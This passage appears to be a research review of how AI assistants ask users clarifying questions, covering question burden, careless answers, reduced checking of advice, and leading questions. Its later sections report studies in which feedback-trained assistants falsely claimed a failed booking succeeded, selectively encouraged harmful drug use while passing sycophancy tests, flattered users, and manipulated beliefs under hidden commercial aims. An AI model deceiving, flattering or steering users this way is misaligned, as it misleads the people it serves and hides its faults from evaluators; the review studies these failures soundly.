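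Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and treated a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking one or two questions did not raise average utility, but asking three did, and asking four raised it the most. An assistant that looks only one question ahead, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, might therefore ask nothing when asking four questions would be better.

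Giving more weight to the worst-off users raised the best number of questions from four to nine and then ten. This result depends on questions being only a small burden. If a question burdens the user as much as a wrong guess does, asking about everything leaves every user with no benefit, and in the two-type model, extreme concern for the worst-off makes it best to ask no questions.

### Describing a want or looking through a list

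An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can also show several options. Suppose someone shopping for boots hasn't specified four either-or features. A list of 16 pairs would cover every combination. Each feature the shopper specifies halves the list, so two answers would reduce it to four pairs. The shopper can therefore spend effort on describing what they want or on looking through the options.

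In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model the best balance between how precisely a shopper describes what they want and how many options the assistant lists. Both a more precise description and a longer list take the shopper more effort. The best balance depends on how the assistant chooses the options. If it draws them in proportion to how likely it thinks the shopper is to want each one, a partial description followed by a moderately long list works best across a range of effort levels. With 15 features and plausible effort levels, the best list has 15 items.

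An assistant can do better by keeping its suggestions closer to what the shopper said. When this closeness is also optimised and there are many features, it no longer helps to combine describing the product with searching the list. The shopper should do only whichever takes less effort for the same amount of information.

The model assumes that the effort of searching grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 5 items to 10 adds as much effort as going from 50 to 100. That may be reasonable for someone glancing at photographs. But someone who reads every specification does ten times as much extra work in the second case, so the model overstates the appeal of long lists for careful shoppers. It also leaves out a benefit of lists seen in the studies of custom feeds, that people often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it.

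### What makes questions tiring

Counting questions is a crude way to measure how much they burden the user. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent asks a customer to confirm which order they mean when the customer has only one order. Another agent proposes a replacement product that only the customer can approve. Each asks one question, but the first agent could have looked up the answer.

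Zhang and colleagues therefore use a language model to score each question's "user-attention cost" from one to three units. Every question starts at one unit. The score rises by up to one unit if the question is hard to read, and by up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the customer had already answered it.

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of transcripts, without knowing the scores, to test whether attention cost matches people's sense of effort. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and were similar in length. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75.0% of their answers. Most of this agreement came from the score for whether the questions were worth asking, which alone identified the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the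 questions did so only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance.

In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators said its questions were more of a burden in 90.8% of their answers, but found the whole conversation more tiring in only 62.5%. A user might prefer three sensible questions to one that makes them repeat themselves.

These percentages come from two people reading simulated conversations, so neither had to stop what they were doing, remember a shoe size or wait for the next question. Zhang and colleagues recommend larger studies in which real users report their effort, fatigue and willingness to continue. In the feed interview of Popowski and colleagues, people who answered an assistant's questions reported about the same effort as those who wrote without an assistant, but they were paid participants.

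Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions agents could ask. The table gives averages for eight language models on simulated retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of all points kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
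| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns make the same results look very different. Agents earned about 35 points without asking anything, so most of their score under a limit didn't come from asking. A limit of one question removed about half of the points that asking added. A limit is better than unlimited questions for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

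Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the user by only 16%, so a fixed limit worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, the burden fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. The same check without the record made results worse because the agents dropped useful questions along with useless ones.

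Some models get much more from their questions than others. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A single limit on questions for all assistants would therefore be a mistake. At the researchers' illustrative exchange rate between questions and points, the three best askers did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

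Asking too little can be the larger problem. On the shopping tasks, customers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. But asking more questions does not reliably help. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do mathematics, coding and writing with a simulated user. Encouraging it to ask more clarifying questions lowered its scores on all three.

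Another approach was more successful. The model drafts an answer privately, predicts how the user would reply, and revises the draft before showing it. Training the model on these predictions reduced the number of replies users had to send by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and improved the work. This saves effort when the user's objection is easy to predict, such as when the draft misses an instruction, but it can't replace a question about something only the user knows.

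### Several agents, one person

How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a person who has to answer questions from two coding agents, both of which have stopped work. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

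In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that lacks some information can search existing records, continue with parts of the task that don't need it, or ask a person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so eventually it is better to ask. For example, if the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

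An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while the work continues. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. But when agents share one person, each question may delay another agent's. Wang and colleagues prove that this means no ranking computed separately for each agent is always best. They propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

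This is a problem for any assistant that assumes a question always burdens the user equally. A question worth asking when the user is free may not be worth asking when six other questions are already waiting. The assistant may not know about those questions if they come from another company's product.

### When people skip questions or answer carelessly

These models have to assume that the burden a question places on the user is known, and most also assume that the answer is true. Wang and colleagues state that answers are correct, and in Park and colleagues' model an answer always reveals the user's real preference. Zhang and colleagues used simulated customers who never got bored. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria allow for an imprecise description, but their model gives the assistant the exact degree of imprecision.

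Tired people often give answers that are just good enough to get past a question, which survey researchers call satisficing. They may choose the first acceptable option, give everything the same rating, or say "don't know" to avoid thinking.

Careless answers reduce utility most on the questions that seemed most valuable. In the example with two groups of five preferences, two truthful answers give a utility of 8. But if an answer is wrong, the assistant gets all five preferences in that group wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, average utility is 8 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 30%, the assistant would do better to guess every preference, which gives an average utility of 5. If careless users pick between two options at random, they are right half the time, so asking stops being worthwhile when more than 60% of answers are careless.

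Skipping a question is as bad for the immediate result as answering it carelessly, assuming that reading the question takes as much effort as answering it. When the user skips, the assistant has to guess, and a guess at even odds is right as often as a random answer. But a careless answer can do more harm later, because it looks like any other answer and an assistant with a memory may act on it for months. If the user skips the question, the assistant can detect that the answer is missing and ask again another day.

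If users answer less accurately as they tire, an assistant may also do best to stop asking early, even if later questions are no more annoying than the first. Suppose a user has several groups of four preferences that always agree, and each question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess. A truthful answer prevents two wrong guesses, so if every answer were truthful, the assistant should ask about every group. But suppose the chance of a wrong answer is 5% for the first question and rises by five percentage points with each one after that. The net benefit is then 0.8 wrong guesses for the first question, 0.6 for the second, and zero for the fifth. If some groups are larger than others, the assistant should ask about those first, before the user gets tired.

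Errors are harder to correct when they all go the same way. If an assistant lists the most popular choice first and tired users pick the first option, their answers will seem to confirm that nearly everyone has popular tastes. The assistant will again misjudge users with unusual tastes. Randomizing the order of the options would turn some of this bias into noise.

Skipping distorts the evidence in another way, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use feedback controls far more than others, and that users sometimes report or reject posts strategically to affect what others see. Platforms reduce this problem by showing survey questions to a random sample, although those sampled can still decline to answer. Sampling also spares everyone else the effort, but the platforms' predictions of how each of them would answer are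 weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation.

Even people who answer may provide little information. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything except a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and they did not attribute this to fatigue. "Worth your time" is a low standard that many posts meet. YouTube has addressed this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that people who liked a video could say how much. An assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" after every answer is likely to collect mostly yeses, some from delighted users and some from users who just wanted to dismiss the question.

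## How answering questions changes the way people check the result

People who have just told an assistant what they want, even carefully, may look less closely at what it gives them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with advice that sometimes broke a requirement shown on the screen. People who had first answered two clarifying questions spent less time reading the advice and accepted more of it, including the faulty advice.

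### The smart lock that arrives too late

The 180 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or booking a dinner for six. Half answered two questions before each piece of advice, and the other half got the advice straight away.

Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the request left open. In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock for the front door, and a neighbour comes in every day to look after the cat.

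| Part | Fixed requirement | Question the assistant could ask | How faulty advice broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The quoted price includes a keypad | Replace the deadbolt, or keep it and have an extra box inside the door? | The keypad costs extra |
| Installation | Finished within one week | Fit it yourself, or have someone fit it? | The mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive |
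| Guest access | Covers all eleven daily visits | Leave access on throughout, or approve each visit? | The schedule covers only seven days |

The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Suppose it asks about installation and guest access, and the participant says they would rather fit the lock themselves. The assistant then recommends this free option and mentions that the bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The recommendation follows the participant's stated preference but misses the one-week deadline. This is a near breach because it concerns installation, which the assistant asked about. Recommending a lock without a keypad would be a far breach because the assistant asked nothing about the lock.

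Each participant got three pieces of advice. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For people who answered questions, one of those two was a near breach and the other a far breach. Participants could catch either kind by comparing the advice with the list of requirements next to it.

A program assembled the advice from paragraphs that language models had written and researchers had checked. If the assistant had not asked about a preference, the program picked one of the two options at random. Participants then either said they would use the advice as written or selected the parts they wanted changed and wrote a follow-up request.

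### Less reading, more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | yes |
| Wrote a follow-up request | 54% | 40% | yes |
| Accepted advice unchanged | 46% | 60% | yes |
| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% | yes |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% | yes |
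| Named the breach in a request | 38% | 30% | no |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | yes |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | yes |
| Need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | yes |
| Usefulness of the advice (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | no |

Reading time differed by 0.54 standard deviations, a medium effect, and overall acceptance differed by 0.38. The time spent deciding differed by 0.42, but that included time spent writing requests, so people who asked for fewer changes would have finished sooner anyway. Reading time doesn't have this problem, and it was also shorter when the advice was correct, so people were not just saving time by overlooking errors.

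Participants' trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people came to see the task as settled without thinking more highly of the assistant.

People who had answered questions accepted faulty advice more often when the breach was near (60%) than when it was far (43%). The rate for far breaches is close to the 39% of faulty advice accepted by people who got no questions, so nearly all the extra acceptance came from near breaches. People also named near breaches less often in their requests (23% compared with 37%).

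At the end, the researchers explained each breach and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed a breach left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. These recollections are not very reliable, because the participants had just heard what the error was, but they suggest that vague doubts seldom lead to a correction.

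The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty advice, but no worse at telling them apart. People accepted correct advice 22 percentage points more often than faulty advice without questions, and 24 points more often with them.

### Why an exchange can make a matter feel settled

Zheng and colleagues draw on a theory of how people reach understanding in conversation. According to Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), a contribution to a conversation requires both an utterance and evidence that the listener has understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". He has good evidence that she understood the question only when she begins to answer it.

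People can't check each other's understanding forever, so they stop when both believe it is good enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this threshold the grounding criterion. A nod or a fitting next remark can be enough to meet it. People also try to limit the total effort both sides put into being understood, so they usually move on once they have such evidence.

Suppose an assistant asks who will fit the lock, then recommends fitting it yourself based on your answer. That is good evidence that it understood you, but no evidence about when the bracket will arrive. In ordinary conversation, confusing the two rarely matters, because a friend who remembers your preference has probably remembered your deadline too. Zheng and colleagues propose that people come to treat a part of the task as dealt with once the assistant has asked about it and used the answer.

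This explanation fits the lower need to double-check and the greater acceptance of near breaches. But the near-breach result has another possible explanation. Paragraphs on parts the assistant had asked about always matched the reader's choice, while the other paragraphs matched it only by chance. A reader may skim a paragraph because it suits them, whether or not the assistant asked about it. People who answered questions had also already thought about the options, which could have made the advice quicker to read. Zheng and colleagues say they can't separate grounding from personalisation with their data, and they think both played a part.

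### What acceptance shows after a question

Accepting advice is behaviour, like clicking on a video, so an assistant that learns from it can run into the click bottleneck again. Suppose a company compares two assistants by how often users accept their advice, and users accept it at the rates in this experiment. One assistant asks nothing and meets every requirement 60% of the time. Users accept its advice 0.6 × 61% + 0.4 × 39% of the time, or about 52%. The other asks two questions and always breaks a requirement, but users also accept its advice 52% of the time. The company would rate the two equally until customers complained about their locks.

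Within a single assistant, the problem is smaller. People were 1.56 times as likely to accept correct advice as faulty advice when the assistant asked no questions, and 1.46 times as likely when it did, so asking questions made each acceptance only slightly weaker evidence that the advice was correct. For near breaches alone, the ratio was 1.27. Rejections became more informative, because people who had answered questions were twice as likely to reject faulty advice as correct advice, compared with 1.56 times for people who hadn't. An assistant that asks questions should therefore pay particular attention when users still reject its advice.

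Follow-up messages also need careful interpretation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare, and some came from users who had talked a model into doing something harmful. After clarifying questions, fewer complaints are only partly a sign of better answers. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of all advice to 11%, presumably because the advice already suited people better. But people also asked for fewer corrections of near breaches, and both changes would look like improvements in a count of complaints.

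People can ask fewer follow-up questions without checking answers less well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with sources or an explanation. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of that paper, sources also helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations could make people rely on answers more.

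Training an assistant on users' immediate reactions can leave them worse off. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0, an unsuitable product scored −1, and a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. As the models trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' actual score fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television, and the model's reply listed two of the options as having 8K resolution when neither did.

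Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for ratings. Satisfaction and the real score now rose together, and the model's answer correctly stated that no option was 8K. Another language model played the shoppers during training, but models trained this way also did better in a later study with real people. None of this involved clarifying questions. But if questions raise satisfaction even when the advice is faulty, an assistant trained on immediate ratings could learn to ask them just to raise satisfaction. A better time to ask the user for a rating of the lock advice is a week later, when they know whether the lock is on the door.

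### When it makes sense to check less

Checking is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort, and the benefit shrinks as errors become less likely. In the experiment, a paragraph on a part the assistant had not asked about had an even chance of going against the reader's preference. Where the assistant had asked, that chance was zero, so it was sensible for people to stop checking whether the advice suited them.

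Questions usually improve answers. Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, had people request short documents and answer some questions. They tended to prefer a version that used their answers over one that didn't. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies with 163 people who brought their own health questions to an assistant. Participants valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several turns. Both papers relied largely on users' own judgements, which may be too favourable after such an exchange. Zhang and colleagues avoided this weakness by using simulated customer-service tasks, in which agents scored about 14 points higher out of 100 when they could ask questions.

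So the mistake in the lock example is narrow. Asking who will fit the lock makes it less likely that the advice will suit somebody else, but it doesn't make the bracket arrive sooner, so the reader has as much reason as before to check the date. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants do extra checks on the parts they have asked about, because users may check those parts least carefully. They also suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked. Just marking a topic as "covered" could make the problem worse.

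Some features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Nobody had to live with the lock or the apartment, and people spending their own money would presumably check more carefully. Participants submitted a prewritten request, whereas most people would remember a deadline they had set themselves. The questions offered just two options and spelled out the advantages and drawbacks. Tix found that people valued open-ended, thought-provoking questions more than simple requests for information, and such questions might make them examine the advice more closely.

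Other features of the study may have hidden part of the effect. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the advice, whereas in a long chat a requirement may be twenty messages back. The researchers also told participants to compare the two and promised £0.20 for careful answers. Some errors are also harder to catch than a missed deadline. In a pilot study with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement but only one caught a factual error that contradicted the sources.

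Two-thirds of the advice was faulty, far more than most people would tolerate for long. Participants also never found out during the task which advice had failed, whereas regular users would learn from bad outcomes. The evidence for shorter reading is fairly strong, but the evidence on acceptance is weaker. The rise in acceptance of the faulty paragraphs, from 57% to 66%, could be due to chance.

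### Telling earned reliance from unearned

Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Researchers often measure the two separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Even together, these measures don't show why someone accepted advice. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to outcome-based measures, which cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

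*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues, 2020) offers a causal test for warranted trust. The trust must come from the system's real ability to do what the user expects of it, so changing that ability should change the trust. The paper gives the example of a polished interface, which often accompanies an accurate model because well-funded developers tend to produce both. But if users trust a model because of its interface, their trust is unwarranted, since it will stay the same when the model gets worse. Clarifying questions could work in the same way. Capable assistants may well ask sensible questions more often, but a user who relies on the questions alone will not notice when the advice gets worse.

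Their test measures trust, changes how well the system performs, and then measures trust again. To apply it here, researchers could give people an assistant for several weeks of real purchases and let them see how each purchase turned out. Some people would get an assistant that breaks one requirement in twenty, and others would get one that breaks eight. Half of each group would answer clarifying questions. If reliance is earned, people should check the worse assistant much more, whether or not it asks questions. If the questions shrink that difference, some of the reliance is unearned. Researchers would need to measure this separately for preferences and for requirements, since an assistant can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

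Researchers would also need to separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting advice that fits. They could record everyone's preferences a week beforehand, mixed in with unrelated questions. Later, only some participants would answer clarifying questions, but the program would choose options at random for everyone. About half the paragraphs would then match the reader's recorded preference by luck. If people read those matching paragraphs less carefully after answering a question, the exchange itself must be making them less careful, because the advice fits equally well in both groups.

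A question whose answer changes nothing is a kind of placebo. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment with a similar placebo, buttons that supposedly regulated people's social media content. The buttons gave only an illusion of control, but people felt more in control and trusted the system more.

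## How an assistant can steer the answers it asks for

An answer that an assistant has influenced is weaker evidence of what the user wants. Suppose an assistant offers a daily news summary, and half its users would like one. It asks each of them, "Would you like a daily summary, or would you rather not have one?" Of the people who want the summary, 90% say yes. So do 30% of the others, perhaps to be agreeable. Before asking, the chance that a particular user wants the summary is 50%. A yes raises it to

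$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%$$

Now suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I set up your daily summary, so that you don't miss anything important?" With this wording, the shares who say yes rise to 95% and 80%.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| People who want the summary and say yes | 90% | 95% |
| People who don't want it and say yes | 30% | 80% |
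| All users who say yes | 60% | 87.5% |
| Chance that someone who says yes wants it | 75% | 54% |
| Chance that someone who says no wants it | 12.5% | 20% |

A yes to the leading question predicts whether a user wants the summary hardly better than a coin toss would. If the company mistakes the leading question for a neutral one, it will conclude that about 96% of users want the summary, when only half do. If it knows how much the wording inflates the answers, it can correct the total, but it needs about seven times as many answers to match the precision of a neutral question, and it still can't tell which of the people who said yes meant it.

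Leading questions also waste the user's effort. Suppose a wanted summary is worth 1 to a user and an unwanted one −1. By the value-of-information rule, the neutral question is then worth 0.3 and the leading one 0.075. If the effort of answering subtracts 0.1, only the neutral question is worth asking. But a company that earns money from each summary will prefer the leading question, which produces 46% more "yes" answers.

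Steering can also change what the user wants, since people often form a preference while answering. The user's yes is then sincere, but it partly reflects what the assistant just said and doesn't show that the summary is good for the user.

### Training on approval

If developers train an assistant on users' approval, it can learn to steer users without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it reached all users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

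OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback was therefore one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates their effects.

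OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the new version, which people seemed to like in small A/B tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. Users' approval was a poor check on the model because OpenAI had trained it partly to win that approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

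In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme behaviour by training small language models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened and ask for more details. Those requests for details looked like clarifying questions, but they postponed the bad news.

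In another task, users talked to the assistant as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In that case, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy were no worse than before training.

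An assistant that interviews its users collects the kind of personal detail that makes this targeting possible. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that if a model can't tell different types of user apart, training will aim at an average over them.

The simulations show that approval can reward such behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. For evidence from real people, they point to concurrent work by Wen and others, who found that training on human judgements led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

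### Hearts, thumbs and long conversations

Meta has since tested training a chatbot on its own users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained one model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

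| Weight on predicted hearts | None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | — | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day, instead of asking what they needed. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without this training. Han and colleagues counted closing questions such as "How can I help you further?", so this result isn't specifically about clarifying questions.

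A more direct finding comes from Meta's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that people often don't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks an early clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues don't say how large this bias is.

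Suppose an immediate answer gets a thumbs-up 5% of the time. A clarifying question gets one only 1% of the time, but the better answer that follows gets one 10% of the time. Per hundred conversations, asking first gets 11 thumbs-ups and answering immediately gets 5. A system that scores each message separately would still learn not to ask, because the question's 1% is lower than the immediate answer's 5%. Scoring the whole conversation would correct this mistake, although flattery could still raise the score.

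Nie and colleagues also tried another signal, whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. This signal probably has the opposite bias, because someone who needs help will usually answer a clarifying question but may stop replying after a complete answer. A model trained on it could learn to ask unnecessary questions or give incomplete answers. This is an inference from how the signal works, not a result from the study.

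Thumbs-ups and long conversations can therefore become new kinds of click. A thumbs-up expresses approval, though, which a click may not. In Han and colleagues' data, when the share of a new user's messages that got hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and people give hearts for many reasons, including politeness at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues also found that their model for predicting hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

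Meta's social chatbots show that a company can have access to users' words and still judge its service by engagement. Nie and colleagues wanted to increase the breadth and depth of people's engagement with the chatbots. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions did so, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Over roughly the course of the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. That improvement doesn't show whether the extra conversation was good for anyone. People may have enjoyed some of it, but some may have been like the unwanted items in the gossip feed.

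### Changes to training that researchers have tried

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. They first added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The models did better on safety tests, however, which could have given their developers false confidence. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to notice.

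Giving approval less weight also helps only partly. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over with the higher weight, but not with the lower one. Even with the lower weight, it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the untrained version and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer is already helpful, but left this for future work.

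Nie and colleagues used thumbs-ups and continued conversations only to help choose which sample answers to train their chatbots on, rather than training on these signals directly. Their reward model preferred one version's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, yet the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. They now aim to keep that preference rate below 65%, and later versions raised engagement again. The limit prevents a faulty prediction from reducing engagement, but it can't stop a chatbot from increasing engagement in ways that harm users' welfare.

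Tracking more kinds of user behaviour may make such problems easier to spot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes predicting several kinds over different periods, instead of a single reaction. Developers can then reward some kinds and penalise others, but they still have to decide which ones are good signs. Waiting for consequences before collecting ratings has more direct support, since the shopping models of Liang and colleagues gave better advice when raters saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

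After withdrawing its April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models before launch. The first two measures address what went wrong, but asking more users for their opinions would probably not have stopped the update, because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

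### When the owner wants a particular answer

An assistant's owner may also have a reason to prefer some answers to others. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn about platform agents, assistants that act for users online but serve the company that controls them. Such an agent could favour the company's own products, or those of sellers who buy advertising or share revenue. It could also influence what users want, through small nudges in conversation or by approving or disapproving of their tastes. Targeted adverts already try to do this, but few people click on them. Kapoor and colleagues expect a platform agent to be more effective because it will know each user as a close friend would.

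The traveller in the earlier example may want either the cheapest flight or a direct one, and values the right flight at 10 and the wrong one at 4. Suppose an airline pays the assistant's owner a commission for direct flights, and the assistant maximises the traveller's benefit plus the commission. If answering takes no effort, the assistant still asks what the traveller wants as long as the commission is less than 6, the amount the traveller loses by getting the wrong flight. If the commission is higher, the assistant books the direct flight whatever the traveller says, so it has no reason to ask.

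The owner can profit from a leading question even if the commission is tiny. If the assistant treats the traveller's answer as the truth, it scores 10 plus the commission when the traveller says "direct" and only 10 when the traveller says "cheapest". It therefore scores higher whenever its wording gets more people to say "direct". The score leaves out the loss to those who would have been happier with the cheap flight, because the assistant has recorded that they wanted a direct one.

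In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied how people's beliefs change when an assistant has a hidden aim. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

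The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the assistant. Four had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, including flattery, appeals to fear and false urgency. Two of these four had a harmful aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on AI, and the other two had a prosocial aim. One harmful version and one prosocial version also had a profile of the participant. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim.

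Participants' ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this is a weak indication of steering because it includes people who talked to an assistant with no hidden aim and counts changes in either direction. Ordinary advice can also change people's minds, and people don't put a slider in exactly the same place twice. A check on whether the assistants had behaved as intended gives a better indication. Participants whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Doubling the odds would, for example, turn a 40% chance into a 57% chance.

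Shen and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so the effects may have faded within days. They also avoided high-stakes topics, and nobody had to invest any money. The assistants' tactics may have mattered as well as their aims, but some evidence suggests that a hidden aim alone is enough. In an experiment by Sabour and others (2025), which Shen and colleagues summarise, people moved towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions when an assistant had a hidden aim. Assistants given only the aim were nearly as effective as those given explicit psychological strategies. An assistant's owner might therefore be able to steer users just by telling it what to sell.

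Recent AI systems can be very persuasive when someone uses them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

But arguing for a view differs from steering someone's answer through the way a question is asked. People can recognise an argument and resist it, but they may not see a leading question as an argument. The question also only has to get a word or a click from them, often on a matter they have hardly considered. With Meta's setting for hiding like counts, far more people kept it on when it was already on than switched it on themselves, without any argument. However, one leading question is much shorter than a debate and may have no effect on someone with a firm opinion. We therefore can't infer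 from the persuasion results how much a question would change people's answers.

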